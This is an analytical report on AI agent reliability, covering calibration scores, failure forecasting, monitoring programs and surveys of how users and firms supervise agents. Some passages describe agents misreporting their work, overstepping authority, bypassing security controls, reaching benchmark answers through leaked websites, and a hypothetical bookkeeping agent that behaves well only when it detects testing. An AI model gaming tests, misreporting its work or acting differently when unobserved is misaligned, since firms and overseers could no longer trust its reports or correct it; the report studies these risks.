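GPT-5.5's reports reduced a user's uncertainty by about 14 percent on GAIA and about 4 percent on τ-bench. A user of Gemini 3.5 Flash would have done better to ignore its reports and assume each time that it had about an 80 percent chance of being right.

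The Princeton team's main predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's stated confidence and the actual outcome. This score can rise with accuracy alone, which is a problem for the team's claim that its measures are independent of accuracy. If an agent always reported its average accuracy as its confidence, and that accuracy improved from 60 to 80 percent, its score would rise from 0.76 to 0.84 even though it had become no better at spotting its own failures. The researchers acknowledge that there are several ways to separate reliability from capability and that theirs may not suit every setting.

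### What a confidence score is worth to a firm

In the worked decision, a firm with an agent that gets 90 percent of tasks right earned 5 per task by checking everything and could earn 9 with perfect foresight. Suppose the agent labels each result "sure" or "unsure". It labels 76 percent of its correct results "sure" and 76 percent of its wrong ones "unsure", which gives a discrimination of 0.76, the same as GPT-5.5's on GAIA.

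If the firm checks only the unsure results, it earns about 5.4 per task, a tenth of the gain that perfect foresight would bring. With a discrimination of 0.72, the label is worth nothing, because slightly more than 4 percent of the "sure" results are wrong. At 100 per error, accepting a "sure" result unchecked costs more than 4 on average, while checking it costs 4. A different spread of confidence scores would give somewhat different values, and the label would be more useful if errors cost less. But a discrimination score well above chance may still not justify skipping any checks.

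How much harm an error does also depends on how the agent fails. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file-management agents that both succeed 80 percent of the time, but one occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder while the other occasionally deletes shared documents. On τ-bench, the newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than old ones. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6 percent of attempts, compared with 64 percent for Claude 3 Haiku. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Another language model judged these violations, so the rates are less certain than the accuracy figures.

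### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Separate measures of reliability are useful until agents stop failing, because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether anyone can find and avoid their failures. They would be unnecessary for an agent that never failed, since it would be perfectly consistent and could correctly report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this point but call the argument "practically vacuous", because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep making benchmarks harder.

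The reply is right about the agents they tested, but the objection becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100 percent. Outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2P − 1)², where P is the accuracy. That minimum is 0.36 at 80 percent accuracy, 0.81 at 95 percent, and 0.96 at 99 percent, so high accuracy forces consistency up. High accuracy also leaves less to gain from predicting failures, as in the worked decision.

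Discrimination has no such minimum. If an agent fails one task in a hundred, its confidence can be just as high on that task as on the rest. If that failure deletes a database, the firm will still want a warning. The objection is therefore stronger for high-volume tasks with small losses than for rare, expensive errors.

The study is narrow, which limits the support it can give either side of this argument. It covers two benchmarks and uses one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) for each. The researchers did not test commercial products such as Claude Code or Codex, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Where a model allowed it, the researchers also used settings that reduce random variation, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the agents tested.

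Mistakes in the tests can make agents look unpredictable. An agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, which is why Gemini 2.5 Pro had a calibration of 0.56 on all 50 airline tasks but 0.77 on the 26 without known errors. The Princeton team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers, sometimes by going straight to a website that hosted them. The final results come from a version that blocks the routes the team found.

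### Forecasts before the work starts

The Princeton agents rated their confidence only after they had finished a task. A manager can still use that rating to decide whether to reject a report, but it comes too late to stop a refund that the agent has already paid. To decide whether to delegate a task at all, the manager needs a forecast before the agent starts.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to forecast whether they would succeed at tasks. Every model tested was overconfident, although most could separate likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at separating them, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models grew more overconfident as they progressed. The models' choices about which tasks to accept were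 roughly rational given their forecasts, so their bad choices came mostly from overconfidence. A firm with good records of past results could correct consistent overconfidence by lowering every forecast, but that would not improve how the forecasts rank tasks by their chance of success.

A separate program can make the forecast instead. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores a language model together with a program that predicts its errors. It measures how many tasks the predictor must reject to keep the error rate on the rest below a chosen limit. If a model gets 80 of 100 tasks right and a user will tolerate 5 percent errors, a perfect predictor rejects 16 tasks and accepts 84, of which four are wrong. A predictor that guesses at random has to reject all 100, because about 20 percent of any batch it accepts will be wrong. This measure is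 more relevant to a firm than an average score, since a less accurate model with a good predictor can leave more work that is safe to delegate than a more accurate model with a poor one.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), led by Lexin Zhou, who also led the study of larger and less reliable models, bases its forecasts on what a task requires. An automated process rates each question on 18 scales, including how much reasoning and knowledge it demands. A predictor then learns how a model's success depends on those ratings. In tests with 15 models and 63 kinds of task, it forecast individual results better than predictors that used the question's text directly, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task. The ratings could also give a user a reason for a forecast, such as an unusually high demand for specialist knowledge.

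Both projects mainly concern single answers from language models, and long agent tasks can go wrong in many more ways. Still, together with the evidence that a model's internal activity contains its own measure of difficulty, the projects suggest that programs can predict some of the failures that surprise people. Having people and programs forecast the same agent's results on the same tasks would show how many, but nobody seems to have done this.

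Inconsistency limits how accurate any such forecast can be. Even a predictor that knew an agent's exact chance of success on every task could not tell which attempts would fail on tasks the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, at least 43 percent of a user's original uncertainty would remain, and probably more than half after accounting for the small number of runs. On τ-bench, the corresponding minimum is about 26 percent. The only way to lower this minimum before the work starts is to make the agent more consistent.

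### Programs that watch the work

A program that monitors an agent at work can get past that limit because it can detect signs of how a particular attempt is going, such as a search that returned nothing or a skipped identity check. Rabanser and colleagues list several ways to build one, including passing the record of the agent's actions to another model or training a predictor on past runs. They did not test these because they wanted a method that anyone with ordinary access to a model could use. Calling another model adds cost and delay, trained predictors need labelled examples, and the major providers do not expose their models' internal activity.

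A second model may also share the agent's weaknesses. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If an agent fails on 10 percent of tasks and an independent checker misses 10 percent of those failures, only 1 percent of all tasks end in an unnoticed error. If the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent, the figure stays close to 10 percent.

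Pan and colleagues argue that an agent that recognises a gap in its reasoning and hands the task to a person has behaved reliably. Many accuracy tests give no credit for this. On GAIA, which requires an exact answer, giving no answer scores the same as giving a wrong one. GAIA scores therefore give developers no reason to prefer an agent that stops when it should.

Any predictor also needs new evidence when the system changes. Pan and colleagues would require new tests of the affected parts whenever a firm changes the model, the instructions or the tools. In the Princeton project, for example, agents had been failing every GAIA task that involved an Excel spreadsheet because the scaffold lacked software needed to open the files. People could have learned to avoid those tasks, and a program trained on the old results would have flagged all of them. After the team fixed the fault, anyone still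 relying on those predictions would have withheld tasks that the agents might now do correctly.

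## What users and firms do with agents in practice

People have adopted AI agents quickly, but most still supervise them. In April 2026, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, polled 1,100 developers and other professionals. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59 percent used agents at work, up from 31 percent in the site's 2025 survey. But 63 percent rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60 percent blocked them from changing a system without approval. People are therefore more reluctant to let agents work unsupervised than to use them at all. It is harder to say whether unpredictable failures are the reason, because most survey questions are about accuracy or trust in general.

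### The reasons people give

In December 2025, Anthropic had a version of Claude interview 80,508 of the company's users in 159 countries. One question was whether AI could develop in ways that went against what they wanted or valued. Unreliability was the most common worry. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 26.7 percent mentioned it, compared with 22.3 percent for jobs and the economy and 21.9 percent for loss of human autonomy.

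This is weak evidence about delegation, since the interviewer did not ask why people kept tasks to themselves. Anthropic's category also covers false statements, invented citations and checks that take so long they defeat the purpose of using AI. It would count people as worried about unreliability whether they find one error in ten too many or could accept that rate but cannot tell where the errors will fall. One American complained of having to doubt everything from a confident but frequently mistaken assistant. This fairly describes the effect of unpredictable errors, but Anthropic printed it as an example of worry about misinformation.

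Anthropic, which sells Claude, used it to classify the answers. It interviewed only people with Claude accounts, so the sample probably leaves out many people who gave up on AI because of its errors. Even so, 37 percent of participants complained at some point in the interview that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, and 79 percent of that group spoke from experience. Nearly half of the lawyers had met the problem first-hand, yet lawyers were also the most likely to report that AI had actually improved their decisions.

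Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked developers how much they trust the output of AI tools and agents at work, and 14,304 people each chose one answer.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
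| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

About four in five developers said their trust depends on the output being easy to check or the stakes being limited. The worked decision includes both the effort of checking and the harm from an error, and the theory predicts that both should matter. But the survey had no answer for developers who trust AI on tasks where they can foresee its mistakes, so we can't tell from it how many do. Stack Overflow also reports that 87 percent now have some trust in AI output, up from 31 percent a year earlier, but the two figures seem to come from different questions. The company sells businesses a knowledge base for use with AI, so it benefits if people believe that AI needs trusted human sources.

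Many people use AI that they do not trust. In DORA, its annual study of software teams, Google Cloud (2025) found that 90 percent of respondents used AI at work and 30 percent had little or no trust in the code it wrote. If both figures cover the same people, at least 20 percent used AI despite that distrust. Google also sells AI tools, but it would have had no reason to seek a finding of high distrust.

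Polls about "barriers" also need careful interpretation. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 47 percent strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents, down from 57 percent the year before, while use nearly doubled. Some of those who agreed may avoid agents because they doubt their accuracy, while others may use agents but watch them closely.

People's memories are also a poor guide to the agent failures they have experienced. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 gave a specific example that fitted the study's definition of a failure. Participants then read scenarios and said whether they had experienced anything similar. Of the 16 who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it unprompted. How often people recalled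 a type of failure had no correlation with how often they recognised it (−0.06). A survey that asks people what holds them back from delegating will therefore miss problems they have forgotten, as well as any they never noticed.

### How people supervise agents

The word "babysitting" in the study's title comes from a Reddit user who watched most of an agent's actions because it so often departed from the request, which made the work take several times longer than doing it by hand. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 posts for complaints about how agents carried out their work, such as changing files that nobody had asked them to touch. They excluded complaints that an agent couldn't solve a problem, so the posts can't show an error rate. Most of the team works at Microsoft, which sells agents, and most of the 73 participants were software engineers or researchers.

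Participants described how they had changed their habits after a failure, or how they would. The most common answer, at 36 percent, was changing the agent's instructions. People tended to restrict an agent's permissions if it had overstepped its authority, and to check its work by hand if it had misreported what it did. After finding that an agent had made unwanted changes, one participant threw them all away, redid the fix, and now inspects every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. Another tells agents not to write code until the two have agreed on the scope, and limits the time and number of attempts.

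People can restrict agents and inspect their work without knowing which task will fail next. Restrictions limit the damage from a failure and inspections make it easier to catch, but both take effort. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) sorts the supervision of coding agents into planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand and updating assets. The worked decision represents all of these with a single checking cost.

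Experiencing failures did not deter these users. People who had experienced a type of failure rated it 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues compare this to a known pattern in risky choices, where people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to one they have experienced. The sample may exaggerate the effect, because it would have excluded anyone who stopped using agents after a disastrous failure.

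The greater willingness could also be misplaced. Participants expected the most serious types of failure, such as an agent bypassing a security control, to be among the hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across 23 types). A long-time user who has seen no such failures may have had none or may have missed them.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they let it run without approvals more often but also interrupt it more. Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. New users interrupted 5 percent of turns, or continuous stretches of work by the agent, while experienced users interrupted about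 9 percent.

Anthropic concludes that users stop approving each step in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong. That would be a reasonable response to failures that are hard to predict but possible to spot. The records are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Some people may have changed the settings just to avoid a tedious prompt, and those who reach 750 sessions are those who found the tool worth keeping. Anthropic also did not measure how many errors users let through, so the extra interruptions could be well timed or too late.

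Anthropic also argues that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". In January 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable, and METR's estimate is for a success rate of only 50 percent. At the stakes in the worked decision, delegating to such an agent without checking its work would lose 45 per task, and checking everything would earn only 1. People may therefore be right to supervise five-hour tasks closely.

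Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence for the overhang. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, these staff build the product, and their company earns more when customers use it for longer jobs.

### How much freedom firms allow

Firms that build agents for others to use impose stricter limits. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people working on 86 agents in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They found that 68 percent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47 percent took fewer than five.

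Most of the interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work. An agent that prepares requests for insurance approval, for instance, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but cannot skip one. Another agent investigates faults in live software and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change the software. Only one of the 20 teams let an agent explore freely, in an isolated test environment with rigorous automated checks.

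Reliability was the main reason for these limits. Asked for their top challenge, 38 percent of practitioners chose a category that combined reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more work, while 17 percent chose compliance and 3 percent chose governance. But a firm could have good reason to limit an agent's steps even if it knew only the average error rate. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, an agent completes five steps without an error 90 percent of the time, ten steps 82 percent of the time and 50 steps 36 percent of the time.

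Some interviews point more directly to unpredictability. Teams said they limited agents' steps partly because the agents tended to plan the same job differently from one run to the next. They also cited the complexity of the problem and the need for speed. Some teams kept older models running beside newer ones because an upgrade could break a workflow built around the old model's behaviour. This gives up some average ability in return for behaviour the firm already knows, a choice that research by Bansal and colleagues on incompatible updates would support.

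The study left out firms that never reached a pilot, so it can't show how many firms avoid agents because of unreliability. The researchers, some of whom work at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, found many participants through their professional networks. They present the percentages as a record of how teams approached the problem in 2025, and today's agents may have longer limits.

### Why software is different

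Delegation has gone furthest in programming. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of agent actions on Anthropic's public API. In a later analysis, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. In an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September.

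Coding agents still fail in ways that are hard to foresee, and in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* they rarely earned full credit on every run of the same task. If unpredictability alone stopped people from delegating, programmers should be among the more reluctant users. Since they aren't, something about software must make up for the unpredictability.

The 90 percent figure overstates how much Anthropic delegates in the strict sense, because it measures who wrote the code, not how closely anyone checked it. The company says that its engineers increasingly direct and review, but also that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Nobody can read 45 times as much code with the same care, so much of the checking must now be done by automated tests or other AI systems, or not done at all.

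The most obvious explanation for why programmers delegate so much is that their work is easy to check. They can see whether a program compiles and run a suite of tests in minutes. Pan and colleagues describe coding as rare in this respect. The team behind the insurance agent may learn of a mistake only after it has cost money or delayed a patient's approval.

Developers' uses of AI fit this explanation. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67 percent of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well and 61 percent to find bugs, but only 20 percent to deploy, run or repair live systems. METR's first trial suggested that AI slows experienced developers most on familiar code, but that is also where they can best recognise a mistake.

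Checking AI-written code also seems to take a lot of time. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66 percent of developers complained of AI answers that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45 percent said that debugging AI code took longer than they expected, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers and concluded that verification has become the bottleneck. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Google Cloud similarly warns that more changes make software less stable unless teams have strong automated tests.

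Another explanation is that mistakes in code are easier to undo. Programmers keep earlier versions of their files and can usually restore one before customers notice anything. In the worked decision, an agent that gets 90 percent of tasks right lost 1 per task when nobody checked it. That loss would become a gain if automated tests costing 0.5 per task caught four errors in five, or if easy repairs cut the loss per error from 100 to 20.

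| | An error costs 100 | An error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | −1 | 7 |
| Cheap tests that catch 80% of errors | 6.5 | 8.1 |

Either change alone would make delegation worthwhile, and with both, the firm gets most of the 9 it could earn with perfect foresight. The agent's failures are equally hard to foresee in all four cases. Live systems lack much of this protection because an error may affect customers immediately, so the low figure for AI use there fits both explanations. The figure may also be low because many developers don't run live systems in their jobs.

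Agents may be better at programming than at most other work. According to Karpathy, AI developers can train models more effectively on tasks that a program can check. Being checkable would then lower both the error rate and the effort needed to catch errors, and comparing programming with other professions could not separate the two effects. Programmers were also the first to build and use agents, and a company that sells an agent has an extra reason to use it. Employees who bear little of the loss from a bug may delegate more than their employer would want, as in the theory of over-delegation.

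Researchers could help distinguish between these explanations by comparing similar software projects that use the same agent but have different amounts of automated testing. If developers delegated far more in the projects with more testing, easy checking would be the likely cause. If they delegated equally regardless of the amount of testing, a low error rate or easy repairs would be a more plausible explanation.

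### Cost, security, liability and missing context

Cost seems to be a shrinking obstacle. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 poll, 38 percent of respondents agreed that cost was a barrier to using agents, down from 53 percent a year earlier. Among senior executives, 75 percent disagreed. Most teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* considered the cost of running a model negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved.

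In the same poll, 44 percent strongly agreed that security was a barrier, only three points fewer than for accuracy. About 69 percent of deployed agents in the production study retrieve confidential data. Even a very low error rate on ordinary work gives little protection against attack, because someone can search for the rare request that makes an agent leak a file.

Older software and compliance rules limited what agents could do in five of the 20 interview cases. Even an agent that never made a mistake would need permission to open the customer database and a way to connect to it. A firm in this position might delegate very little for reasons unrelated to predicting failures.

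There is much less evidence that liability stops people from delegating. In Anthropic's interviews, it appears only within a wider category of worries about governance, which 14.7 percent of people raised. In principle, liability could matter even when everyone can predict the agent's performance. A pharmacist who would lose a licence over one wrong prescription has a reason to check every prescription, whatever average error rate the employer would accept. Better forecasts would reduce the number of wrong prescriptions, but the pharmacist would still be liable for the rest.

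Missing information can be observed when people interrupt an agent or when it stops to ask. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by users. The most common reason was to supply technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Claude itself most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13 percent) or to ask for a password or other access (12 percent).

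An agent that lacks context can seem unpredictable. Suppose a supplier agrees by phone to a discount, and the accounts office's agent then rejects the invoice because the amount is too low. A manager reading the results would see an inexplicable failure on an ordinary invoice. The clerk who took the call could have foreseen the failure and prevented it with one line of instructions. Some of the unreliability users report may therefore call for better records and clearer requests more than for a better model.

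Agents can also help by asking users for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it has some ability to recognise when it needs help. Anthropic cautions that it may still ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

### Whether unreliability keeps flawed systems out of high-stakes work

Some researchers see people's caution as a safeguard. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (also a researcher on the Princeton reliability study) argue that an AI system will have to perform reliably in less important settings before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. A system that takes instructions too literally or lacks common sense would fail in those settings and not be given more important work. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*,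 Browne and Bailey (2025) describe a similar expectation that leaders will not adopt military AI that is routinely unreliable. They offer no data on adoption, and they also note that people have both trusted military automation blindly and rejected its advice outright.

The safeguard works only if buyers start with low stakes, the flaws show up there, and buyers respond to what they see.

Firms often start with low-stakes uses. Just over half of the deployed agents in the production study served a firm's own employees, and interviewed teams said they started there because errors matter less and experts are nearby. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions agents took through its public interface. It also estimated that only 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in a sample of just under a million. Claude made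 these classifications and could not always distinguish real actions from tests.

But people are not always more cautious with harder work. They were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones, probably in part because approving hundreds of steps one at a time is impractical. Much AI use also never goes through a buyer's trial. A lawyer, for example, can consult a chatbot about a high-stakes contract without waiting for one.

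Low-stakes trials reveal common flaws much better than rare ones. If a system fails on one task in a thousand, a trial of 500 similar tasks has a 61 percent chance of showing no failure. Real trials may reveal even less, because later tasks can differ from the early ones, as they did for the radiologists who saw ten correct suggestions in a row. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI system can pass a demonstration under operational conditions and still fail on inputs unlike those in its training. If the users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues are right that serious failures tend to be harder to notice, a trial is most likely to miss the most serious ones.

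The evidence on how buyers respond to unreliable agents is mixed. Firms limit agents' steps and permissions because of reliability problems, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But individual users approve more of an agent's actions in advance as they gain experience, and some use tools they distrust. The consultants and physicians in earlier experiments also followed wrong advice, and there was little sign that fear of errors kept them from seeking advice. Caution may be more dependable when an organisation builds it into a workflow than when each user has to maintain it.

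A trial is better at exposing incompetence than bad aims. An incompetent bookkeeping agent will make mistakes in a trial at roughly the rate it makes them later, provided the work is similar. An agent that would divert money whenever it judged that nobody was looking could keep perfect books throughout the trial, and a firm that selects agents for reliability would then give it access to larger accounts. Such an agent would need to recognise that it was being tested, as models did in the experiments that Tomašev and colleagues cite, but those experiments do not show that any agent now in use has such aims.

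Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for before release and keep monitoring afterwards. They may be right, but then developers provide the protection. A buyer who waits for visible mistakes would have no reason to turn away the dishonest bookkeeper.
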